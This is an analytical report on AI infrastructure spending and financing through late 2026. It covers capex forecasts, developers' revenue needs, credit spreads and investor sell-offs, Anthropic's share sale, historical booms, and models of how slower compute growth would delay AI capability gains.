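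UBS's newest path implies that capex almost doubles in 2026, grows by 40% in 2027, and then grows by only 7% in 2028. Others also expect spending to level off. According to Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a macro force*, the investment firm Apollo finds that consensus forecasts put hyperscaler capex at about 3% of US GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, more than twice the peak of the telecom boom in 2000. In its October report, UBS says growth could peak in 2027 because of pressure on cash flows and a growing need for outside finance. Given how far off the earlier forecasts were, the 7% is weak evidence about what companies will do in 2028, but better evidence that UBS doesn't expect them to find the money for another year like 2026.

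Much of the increase in 2027 would also pay for higher prices rather than more compute. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by 36% in 2027 and their value by more than 90%, according to UDN's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%*. The average server would cost about 40% more, though it would also be newer and faster. TrendForce attributes its latest upward revision to server prices, component shortages and suppliers' demands for advance payment.

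UBS's September forecast goes further. Ekonomim's *UBS* reports that spending on memory chips would rise from $367 billion to $923 billion, while all other AI capex would fall from $631 billion to $525 billion. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's estimate that all AI servers in 2027, including their memory, will be worth about $920 billion. But if either firm is even roughly right about prices, AI companies will need much more revenue per unit of compute than before.

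UBS's figures for the three years add up to $3.9 trillion. Under the worked example's assumptions, end customers would have to pay $1.95 trillion a year by 2029 to cover that spending if chips last six years, or $2.9 trillion a year if they last three. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion in the autumn of 2026.

### How much compute frontier developers use

Those two companies do not have to earn all of that money, because they use only a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, between 600,000 and 700,000. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million. If installation takes three to six months, between 12 and 16 million were running,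 so the three companies had 20–30% of working compute.

Google and Meta own another third, but they also use it to rank posts, choose advertisements and serve cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses that their frontier AI divisions get about half of that share, or 15% of the world total. The five developers therefore probably had less than half of the world total between them. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data work.

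A developer can use this headroom to grow faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an Epoch AI example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates. Their share rises by a third each year and reaches 84% after five years. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

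To keep quadrupling computing power every year after 2027, the industry would have to roughly triple its capex annually, because Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar improves by only about 30% a year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Capex would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, about 8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

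Epoch AI published this in May 2026, before UBS forecast such a sharp slowdown for 2028. Under that forecast, the headroom would run out sooner. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year and nobody retires old chips, the world's stock of compute grows 2.7-fold in 2026, 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028.

| End of year | Share if OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year | Share if they triple it |
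|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 30% | 22% |
| 2027 | 55% | 31% |
| 2028 | more than 100% | 53% |

The two companies could triple their compute in 2028 but not quadruple it, because there would not be enough compute in the world. OpenAI's plans imply that its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year through 2027, and more efficient chips would raise the growth in its computing power to about threefold a year. The slower column therefore seems more likely, unless rising memory prices cancel out the improvement in chips.

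Other customers hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts, so a developer that wants more has to outbid them, as Anthropic did when it rented an entire data centre from xAI. If OpenAI and Anthropic used half of the compute bought with the $3.9 trillion of spending that UBS estimates, they would need almost $1 trillion a year in revenue by 2029, or 7.5 times their current combined run rate. Anthropic's forecast for its own 2028 revenue was less than $200 billion.

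Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop even after the headroom is gone. Companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips, and each year's chips are better.

### Which revenue counts

Adding up companies' reported AI revenue would make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI product, the software company that sells it pays Anthropic $50, and Anthropic pays Amazon $30 for compute. The three suppliers report $180 of revenue, but only $100 came from a customer outside the industry. UBS points to the growth of Google Cloud, which reached 103% in the third quarter of 2026, as a sign that AI spending is paying off. Some of that growth comes from AI developers' payments, so it cannot be added to the developers' own sales.

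Jessica Wachter, a finance professor quoted by Mint, finds it reassuring that people pay OpenAI and Anthropic, which in turn pay the hyperscalers. Her argument became much stronger once Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill.

Other AI revenue is easy to miss. Meta attributes much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook, and a 30% rise for Instagram videos, to AI recommendations. Epoch AI thinks such improvements could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta, which reports all of that money as advertising revenue. These systems run on the same kinds of chips, so a fair comparison with capex has to include the revenue they generate.

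UBS expects lower prices to spread AI more widely but warns that they could also reduce suppliers' profits, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027*. If Exponential View's estimate of how much use rises when prices fall also held for larger cuts, halving the price would raise revenue by 5% to 50%, far less than the 7.5-fold increase that OpenAI and Anthropic might need. Most of the growth would have to come from AI doing work that it can't do today.

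AI revenue can also replace money the same companies already earn. UBS notes that Alphabet's search revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter even though the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, because Google earns less from AI Mode, its chatbot-like search, than from ordinary results. If AI answers bring in $10 billion but cost Google $6 billion in search advertising, only $4 billion is available to pay for new data centres. But Google might otherwise have lost those searches to ChatGPT, in which case the spending protected existing revenue and may have been worthwhile even if total sales did not grow.

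Businesses face a similar choice between spending new money on AI and cutting other software to pay for it. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized* reports that roughly 60% of firms expect to expand their AI budgets significantly, but that it isn't clear which they will do. An AI developer can grow either way, but existing technology budgets are too small to pay for all the planned spending. Bain calculated that if companies shifted all their spending on their own computers to the cloud, and also reinvested what AI saved them on sales, marketing, customer support and research, they would still fall $800 billion short of the $2 trillion.

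The remaining source is what employers spend on labour. In November 2025 UBS assumed that labour accounts for half of a $117 trillion world economy, that AI can automate a third of labour tasks, and that AI companies capture 10% of the value of that work. It estimated the resulting revenue at $1.5 trillion a year, although those rounded inputs multiply to $1.95 trillion. The higher figure happens to match what customers would need to pay by 2029 for UBS's three years of capex, if chips last six years, but UBS did not say when the revenue would arrive. The 10% share is also a guess, and each percentage point lost to competition would cut AI companies' revenue by about $195 billion a year.

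## What happened when investors doubted the returns

Doubts about AI have led investors to sell AI shares at least five times since January 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more after the first three sell-offs. If outside funding depended heavily on investors' confidence, companies should have ordered less compute. It is too early to know the full effect of the last two sell-offs, in July and autumn 2026, but the autumn one has made borrowing far more expensive for weaker companies.

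### Four scares before autumn 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at less than $6 million. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than planned, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by almost $600 billion. A week later Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion in 2025, and in July it raised the figure to $85 billion. Meta raised its plan from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion in April. Microsoft dropped some data centre leases, according to analysts at the bank TD Cowen, but kept its overall plan. Investors were worried about how much compute AI needs, so this episode is a poor test of how spending reacts to weak revenue.

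Investors' next doubts did concern customers. In August 2025, *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, said that 95% of organisations had earned no return on their generative AI projects. On 19 August the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell about 1.5% and Nvidia fell 3.5%. The report's evidence was thin. It came from about 50 interviews, a survey of roughly 150 managers and a review of public announcements. The report also counted a pilot as a failure if it had not yet had a measurable effect on profits. In October Alphabet raised its capital spending plan for 2025 again, to $91–93 billion.

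By November 2025 investors were worrying about debt. Meta had just sold $30 billion of bonds, and Oracle was borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. The Nasdaq fell about 8% in three weeks, and Oracle's shares lost 11% on 11 December after the company raised its spending plan. Applied Digital, which was building a data centre for CoreWeave, had to pay 10% on its junk bonds (bonds from risky borrowers) that November. By June 2026 it could raise $1.59 billion at 7%, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). Meanwhile, the large companies had raised their spending plans. Their January guidance for 2026 totalled at least $640 billion, about two and a half times what they spent in 2024, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

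In July 2026 Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised the upper end of its capital expenditure plan for the year from $190 billion to $205 billion. Other hyperscalers' shares fell too. One analyst quoted by Mint complained that Alphabet was asking investors to back the programme "before its return is visible". Alphabet kept the higher plan in October. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, 15% more than in the second.

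The four companies' combined spending shows the same pattern. The 2026 figures are calculated from Fitzgerald's totals, and the earlier ones come from the companies' quarterly results.

| Scare | Capex in that quarter ($bn) | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | 77 | 96 | 113 | +47% |
| MIT report, August 2025 | 113 | 127 | 133 | +18% |
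| AI debt, late 2025 | 127 | 133 | 172 | +35% |
| Alphabet's plan, July 2026 | 210 | 205–225 (planned) | – | – |

Two quarters is a short time for this test, because a company can't easily stop a half-built data centre and much of the spending was already under contract. Spending plans are better evidence because managers can change them within weeks, and those mostly rose too. But AI revenue was growing very fast throughout, so the companies could answer doubtful investors with sales figures. These episodes therefore don't show what the companies would do if sales stalled.

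### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq closed at a record on 6 October 2026 but was close to a one-month low by 15 October. CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that rising interest rates would hurt AI investment. At the end of the month, third-quarter results from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft cut their combined market value by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarises a Financial Times article. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the losses to the $828 billion that five technology companies could spend on infrastructure in 2026.

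The Nasdaq fell 5.52% in one day in early November, its largest one-day fall in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). Chipmakers' shares fell most. The Philadelphia semiconductor index was up 106.6% for the year in mid-June and still up about 43% on 16 November, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026). The index therefore fell about 31% in five months. On 25 November the Nasdaq was briefly 20% below its recent high.

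Some of this had little to do with AI's returns. Nvidia's shares fell when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and rose when he returned on the 23rd. On the 25th, the US president announced new tariffs on major trading partners. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) quotes Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG, who considered Huang's return a minor matter. He thought the real problem was higher interest rates, because they made investors doubt the financing behind AI's expansion.

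Government bond yields don't fit that explanation perfectly. The ten-year US Treasury yield fell from 5.13% on 16 November to 4.82% on 25 November, while AI shares kept falling. Nervous investors were buying government bonds for safety, which pushed yields down. AI companies did not benefit because they pay the government's rate plus a premium for their own risk, and that premium was rising.

### What lenders charged weaker borrowers

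Lenders call the premium a spread and measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Reuters examined 110 bonds and found that spreads rose by very different amounts over the three months to early December, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The last column below shows how much each increase adds to the yearly interest on $10 billion of new debt.

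| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) | Extra interest ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 | 30 |
| Data centre projects | 118 | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 | 178 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 | 557 |

The increase hardly matters to the four largest companies, which together spend more than $700 billion a year, but it does matter to a data centre project that starts paying interest years before it collects any rent. Lenders also distinguish between tenants. The spread rose by 61 basis points for a company that leases a data centre to Amazon and by 290 basis points for one that leases to CoreWeave.

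CoreWeave issued bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). They yielded about 15% by mid-October, and its unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5% in early December. The price of credit default swaps, which pay out if CoreWeave fails to repay its debt, also jumped. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* gives a price of nearly 1,038 basis points, or about $1 million a year to insure $10 million of debt.

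That price gives a rough estimate of the default risk. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, the insurer pays the other 60%. An annual premium of 10.4% then covers a yearly default risk of 10.4 ÷ 60, or about 17%, which compounds to 61% over five years. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* cites a similar figure, 60%, from ICE Data Services. The real risk is probably lower, because insurers also charge for the danger of being wrong.

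CoreWeave's problem was the cost of its expansion. In the latest quarter it had reported by then, its revenue rose 112% to almost $2.6 billion, but its net loss more than doubled to $626 million, largely because of interest. Analysts expect it to spend about $50 billion a year from 2027 to the end of the decade. Deutsche Bank estimates CoreWeave's order backlog at more than $100 billion, about two-thirds of it from customers with good credit ratings. Nvidia has also agreed that until April 2032 it will buy any compute CoreWeave can't sell.

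These contracts and chips let CoreWeave borrow more cheaply than its bond yield suggests. It plans not to issue new unsecured debt at current yields through 2027, and it expected to pay 7–7.5% on its next loan, which is secured by Nvidia chips. That loan should cover more than 90% of the spending it is meant to fund. Even if CoreWeave had to raise the last 10% at 17.5%, its average borrowing cost would be about 8.3%. Burns (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that analysts see other ways for such companies to raise money, even though a Korean neocloud's share sale had just gone badly.

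Lenders are still lending but have become choosier. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that "there is still a price" for projects far from completion, but that investors demand more for the risk (interview in KSL's *Private credit roundup*). The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Reuters reporting, describes banks tightening terms even for loans that hyperscalers guarantee, and neoclouds shelving bond sales. If that is right, the guarantees behind much of Anthropic's capacity protect it less than they did in the summer. Broadcom, which guarantees some of Anthropic's leases, already has the highest spread of the five chipmakers Reuters examined.

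If a neocloud gets into financial trouble, the main risk to frontier developers is losing data centres that it hasn't built yet. OpenAI has committed about $22 billion to CoreWeave. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its creditors would want to keep collecting rent from the working sites, but they might not pay to complete the unfinished ones. The research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently. Stronger companies could buy many of them, and their chips would then keep running.

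Oracle is a greater concern for OpenAI because it is one of OpenAI's main suppliers. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warns that a cut to Oracle's BBB credit rating could force some funds to sell its bonds, because they are only allowed to hold debt above a certain grade. That could raise Oracle's borrowing costs just as it has to build capacity for OpenAI.

### Cash shortages at the largest companies

In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, of $36.4 billion. A year later it was negative $45.2 billion, and Meta had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed its shares in 2012.

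| Third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.3 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 |

The capital expenditure figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft come from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Meta's capital expenditure and all the cash flow figures come from Finance.ua. Asianet Newsable puts Amazon's cash shortfall at only $7.6 billion, but that figure probably covers the past twelve months, because the $14.8 billion it gives for comparison is the twelve-month figure Amazon reported in 2025.

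The companies responded by looking for more money. Meta planned to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*. Finance.ua reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would support the sale, so Meta's chip suppliers would help it pay for chips. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities. The two sums total 16 times the two companies' cash shortfall in the third quarter, so they were evidently preparing to spend more. Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash left over, offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees.

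The companies' spending plans for 2026 barely changed. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The combined range went from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. The flat quarter is weak evidence of a retreat, because Amazon had spent about $20 billion more than analysts expected in the third quarter, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised "meaningfully more" for 2027. SpaceX planned to increase its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, but its suppliers may not be able to deliver that much even if it finds the money.

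### Anthropic's share sale

In October, investors in talks with Anthropic valued it at about $2 trillion. A week later, after it told them about its slower third quarter, they valued it at about $1.5 trillion. On 18 November, during a sell-off, it sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70–78. The journalist Moran reports that it sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. That is about a fifth more shares than planned, and the planned sale would have raised at most $63 billion.

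*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. The shares fell below $83 on 24 November and reached a low of $73.85 the next day. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that by 3 December they had risen to a record $122.18, which valued the company at about $1.63 trillion.

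| | Share price ($) | Market value ($tn) |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price, 18 November | 83.00 | 1.11 |
| First close, 19 November | 97.17 | 1.30 |
| Low, 25 November | 73.85 | 0.99 |
| Record, 3 December | 122.18 | 1.63 |

The first three market values use the number of shares implied by the fourth, and leave out shares that employees and others can still claim. Moran includes these shares and gets a value of about $2 trillion at the opening price, equivalent to about $1.5 trillion at $83. The sale price therefore matched what investors had been offering after seeing the third-quarter figures.

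The lower valuation diluted Anthropic's existing shareholders more, but it did not leave the company short of money. Anthropic had to give up about 5.5% of the company to raise $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, compared with about 4% at $2 trillion. In terms of the budget identity, slower revenue growth made outside money more expensive, but Anthropic still raised more than it had planned. The article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) puts the total proceeds at $91.6 billion, presumably because the banks used most or all of their option to buy extra shares. That would cover about 15 months of payments at the rate Anthropic has promised for its first year of contracts.

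According to the same article, Amodei announced in an essay a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first main stage of training, for Anthropic's next top model. Investors apparently took the delay as good news because it eased their fear of regulation. Anthropic had around $220 billion from its September cash balance and the share sale, so it can't have been short of money for a training run.

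Changes in Anthropic's value also affect its partners' reported profits. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter, mostly from its Anthropic stake, then a net expense of $1.2 billion in the third. Some of Anthropic's earlier shareholders can sell from 15 December, which could lower its share price again. OpenAI's listing, expected by early 2027, will test investors' patience more because OpenAI earns less than Anthropic and lost far more in 2025.

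### A peak in 2026 or a delay

Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least enter a mid-cycle correction. He expects any downturn to start in the credit market, where spreads have widened and investors have become less willing to finance AI projects, according to a summary in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). The four largest technology companies' plans are still growing, and analysts expect their capital spending to reach $1.04 trillion in 2027.

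UBS thinks a broad collapse is less likely than delays to some projects, higher borrowing costs and mergers among neoclouds. Its main reason is that neoclouds account for only about 8% of AI capital expenditure, or $112 billion in its forecast for 2027. If neoclouds cancelled half of that and nobody else stepped in, total AI spending would grow by 34% instead of 40%.

For spending to peak in 2026, the big four would have to cut it. They spent about $210 billion in the third quarter, and keeping that pace throughout 2027 would bring the year's total to $840 billion, at least 14% more than in 2026. A 2026 peak would require them to spend about 29% less in 2027 than analysts expect. Wood's alternative, a mid-cycle correction, would require much less. A few cancelled projects and a slower year might qualify, and UBS expects something similar.

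UBS also lists developments that would change its mind, as Asianet Newsable reports:

- AI developers' revenue growth slows significantly.
- Cloud companies' customers use less of their capacity.
- Cheaper AI doesn't attract enough extra use to fill new data centres.
- Better algorithms sharply reduce the need for compute.
- Larger investments stop producing matching gains in capability.
- Financial conditions make hyperscalers unwilling to fund new investment.

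Of these, slower revenue growth is the closest to happening, after Anthropic's third-quarter results. But cloud sales growth sped up in the third quarter, from 43% to 48% at Microsoft's Azure and from 47% to 62% at Oracle's cloud. A 15-basis-point rise in spreads is unlikely to deter a hyperscaler. On the evidence to early December, UBS has the better case for 2027, but Wood is right to watch lenders, since even the largest companies now need outside money.

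A slowdown may come later than either of them discusses. The research firm SemiAnalysis cited weaker demand, tighter financing and regulatory scrutiny when it cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by about 28% for 2028 and about 40% for 2030, according to IBTimes Australia's *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower*. Contracts that companies have already signed would produce a similar pattern, with a slowdown affecting spending little next year and more after that.

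### Railways, telecoms and AI winters

British railways in the 1840s are an early example of this delay. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. But construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, or roughly 7% of national income. Investors had paid only a deposit for their shares and owed the rest in instalments as the work progressed, so many had to keep paying for railways they no longer believed in. By the early 1850s construction spending had fallen by about three-quarters, and companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had authorised.

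Rail travel kept growing, from about 50 million journeys in 1847 to about 70 million in 1850, because lines ordered during the boom were still opening. Engineers also kept improving the technology, and laid the first steel rails in 1857. John Turner, a financial historian quoted by Mint, calls such episodes a "useful bubble" because investors may lose money but society still gets the infrastructure.

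US telecoms companies cut capital expenditure after the dot-com boom, from almost $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Internet traffic still roughly doubled each year, and the number of high-speed lines in the United States rose from about 7 million at the end of 2000 to 28 million three years later. Companies could carry the extra traffic cheaply because they were using only a few per cent of the fibre they had laid, and because new equipment sent more data through each fibre. But research at the equipment suppliers suffered. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, shrank from more than 100,000 employees to about 35,000.

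Railway track and fibre last for decades, so they could still be used when demand grew later, whereas AI chips may be worth little after three to six years. If companies stopped buying chips, the world's stock of useful compute would start to shrink within a few years, although the buildings and power connections would remain. Telecoms companies had a huge surplus of capacity when they lost their funding, but AI developers in 2026 were short of compute and paying high prices for it, which gives lenders a better reason to finance more. The shortage could end quickly if demand weakened while chips already on order were still arriving.

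The AI funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s, known as AI winters, involved the same technology but much less money, most of it from governments. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and public support shrank to a few universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA did not replace a speech recognition programme worth about $3 million a year when it ended in 1976. During the next winter, DARPA cut its basic AI research from about $47 million in 1987 to about $31 million in 1989. The market for specialised AI computers, worth around half a billion dollars a year, collapsed at about the same time.

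During the second AI winter, companies kept running expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists, though many found them expensive to maintain. Research also continued. A 1986 paper popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, and by 1989 researchers at Bell Labs had a neural network that could read handwritten digits.

That research needed little money and benefited from faster computers that other customers had paid for. Chips would have kept improving in the 1980s even if nobody had bought them for AI. Today AI companies are among the chip industry's largest customers, so a deep cut in their spending would also leave chipmakers with less money to develop the next generation.

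## How less money would affect capability growth

If companies cut their AI spending, they would still receive the machines they had already ordered, and each dollar they still spent would buy more compute than it had a year earlier. The world's stock of compute would therefore keep growing even after a fairly severe cut, but more slowly. The effect on AI models would depend on what developers gave up and on whether they could find better algorithms without running ever larger experiments.

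### Three spending paths

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36–66%). Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 49% figure uses the chips' rated peak speed and leaves out the cost of servers and buildings, so it may overstate the improvement for a whole data centre. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI had used a figure of about 30%.

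Nobody seems to have measured how fast owners retire AI chips. The first table below assumes that they retire a sixth of the stock each year, which corresponds to an average life of six years. It sets the world's stock at 100 at the end of 2026. The UBS spending figures used earlier imply that chips bought during 2026 make up about 60 of that 100. Each year's stock is then

stock at year end = 5/6 × stock a year earlier + 60 × (spending ÷ 2026 spending) × 1.49^(years since 2026)

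| Compute stock at year end | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 40% a year | 100 | 208 | 435 | 907 | 1,892 | 109% |
| Spending stays flat | 100 | 173 | 277 | 429 | 654 | 60% |
| Spending halves in 2027 and stays there | 100 | 128 | 173 | 244 | 351 | 37% |

The first path extends UBS's forecast for 2027 to the end of the decade, which would take annual spending from $1 trillion to $3.8 trillion. Even if spending halves, the stock grows 3.5-fold in four years. On the first path it would reach that size in autumn 2028, so halving the budget delays that growth by a little over two years.

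| Stock at the end of 2030 | Spending grows | Stays flat | Halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 1,892 | 654 | 351 |
| Performance per dollar improves 30% a year | 1,209 | 445 | 247 |
| Owners retire a third of the stock each year | 1,672 | 533 | 277 |
| Both | 1,040 | 347 | 183 |

Under the first set of assumptions, the stock would shrink in 2027 only if spending fell by more than 80%.

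Spending is unlikely to halve as early as 2027, because companies have already signed contracts for much of that year's compute. If spending instead rises 40% in 2027 and drops to half its 2026 level in 2028, the stock doubles in 2027, grows by only 15% in 2028 and reaches 397 by the end of 2030.

### What a developer would cut first

Weak demand frees chips for research, but it also reduces the income that pays for them. At Anthropic, the lost income would far exceed the value of the freed chips. In the first half of 2026, the company spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers and earned $16.3 billion from them. With a third less demand, it would have had about $0.8 billion of compute to spare and $5.4 billion less revenue, before any saving on partner fees. The lost revenue would have paid for most of the $5.9 billion or more that Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic spent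 on training, research and its own use of Claude.

The spare chips would not speed up research by much either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. In his baseline, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. An extra $0.8 billion would have given Anthropic about 13% more research compute, and so about 6% faster progress. If the company later had to halve its research compute for lack of income, progress would be 29% slower. The square root is an assumption, but in any model with diminishing returns, losing a given amount of compute slows progress more than gaining the same amount speeds it up.

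Some chips may also be unsuitable for a new purpose. As Gan points out, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that leased or dedicated machines could prove poorly suited to its needs.

A developer short of money would probably cut orders for future compute first, since that loses no customers and stops no running experiments. It could then limit free use. After that, research looks more likely to be cut than paid use. Each dollar of compute for paying customers brought Anthropic almost $7 of revenue, which the company would lose immediately if it cut that compute, whereas the effects of weaker research would only appear in later models.

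But a developer that cuts research too far will lose its customers to a competitor with a better model. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan depends on AI taking over AI research. Anthropic would therefore have strong reasons to protect that work, and it would have enough cash to do so for some time. OpenAI, which earns less and has lost more, might have to decide sooner whether to cut research. Which company would face that decision first is a guess, because neither company's annual revenue has yet fallen.

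Cuts to research might not be visible at first. Most research compute goes into experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training uses only a tenth of it. A developer could then double its training compute by diverting a ninth of the compute it uses for experiments. Its next model would still be larger, but the search for better algorithms, which later models depend on, would slow down.

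### Time horizon under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues give the most direct estimate of how slower compute growth would affect capability. They start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. The time horizon measured by the research organisation METR doubled about every seven months, and the compute used for training and experiments grew exponentially.

Their model has two equations:

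Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation describes how experiments improve algorithms, where λ sets how much running more experiments helps and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The result follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β.
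2. If E grows steadily, A catches up until the growth rate is constant. Algorithms then grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. The authors argue that this adjustment takes only months when compute grows as fast as it has.
3. Time horizon grows at γ times the combined growth of C and A, where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms.
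4. If C and E both grow at rate g, time horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Since time horizon and compute both grew steadily, the authors infer that γ was constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so halving the rate turns fourfold growth into twofold growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, time horizon doubles about every seven months if compute grows fourfold a year, and about every 14 months if compute grows twofold a year.

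They tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family used nearly the same algorithms at every size, so if γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute.

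The test covered only two model families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the largest models gained less than a straight line predicts. Even a good fit would be consistent with other theoretical models in which γ is constant, so the test provides little evidence about whether experiments drive algorithmic progress.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast assumes that compute keeps growing at its 2029–30 rate after 2030.

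| Task length and success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 2 years |
| One week, 50%, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before compute growth slows. If γ falls, which would be consistent with the weaker gains of the largest models, the delays grow because each milestone then needs more compute. The dates depend on a spending plan that is now more than a year old.

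The model leaves out researchers. If a variant includes them and assumes OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowers the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI agents made the supply of research labour grow fourfold a year, and compute was also growing fourfold a year before the halving, the same equation would give a fall of only about a third. Those agents would need compute as well, so this last estimate probably understates the slowdown.

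### Whether better algorithms need large experiments

The table assumes instead that algorithms improve at a fixed rate, regardless of how much compute is available. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, in the past, developers needed about 3.5 times less training compute each year to get the same result, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37 times. The table uses the central estimate and also assumes that a developer's research compute grows at the same rate as the world's compute stock in each of the three spending cases.

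| Growth of compute | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute | Doubling time if algorithms improve anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as in the past | 7 months | 7 months |
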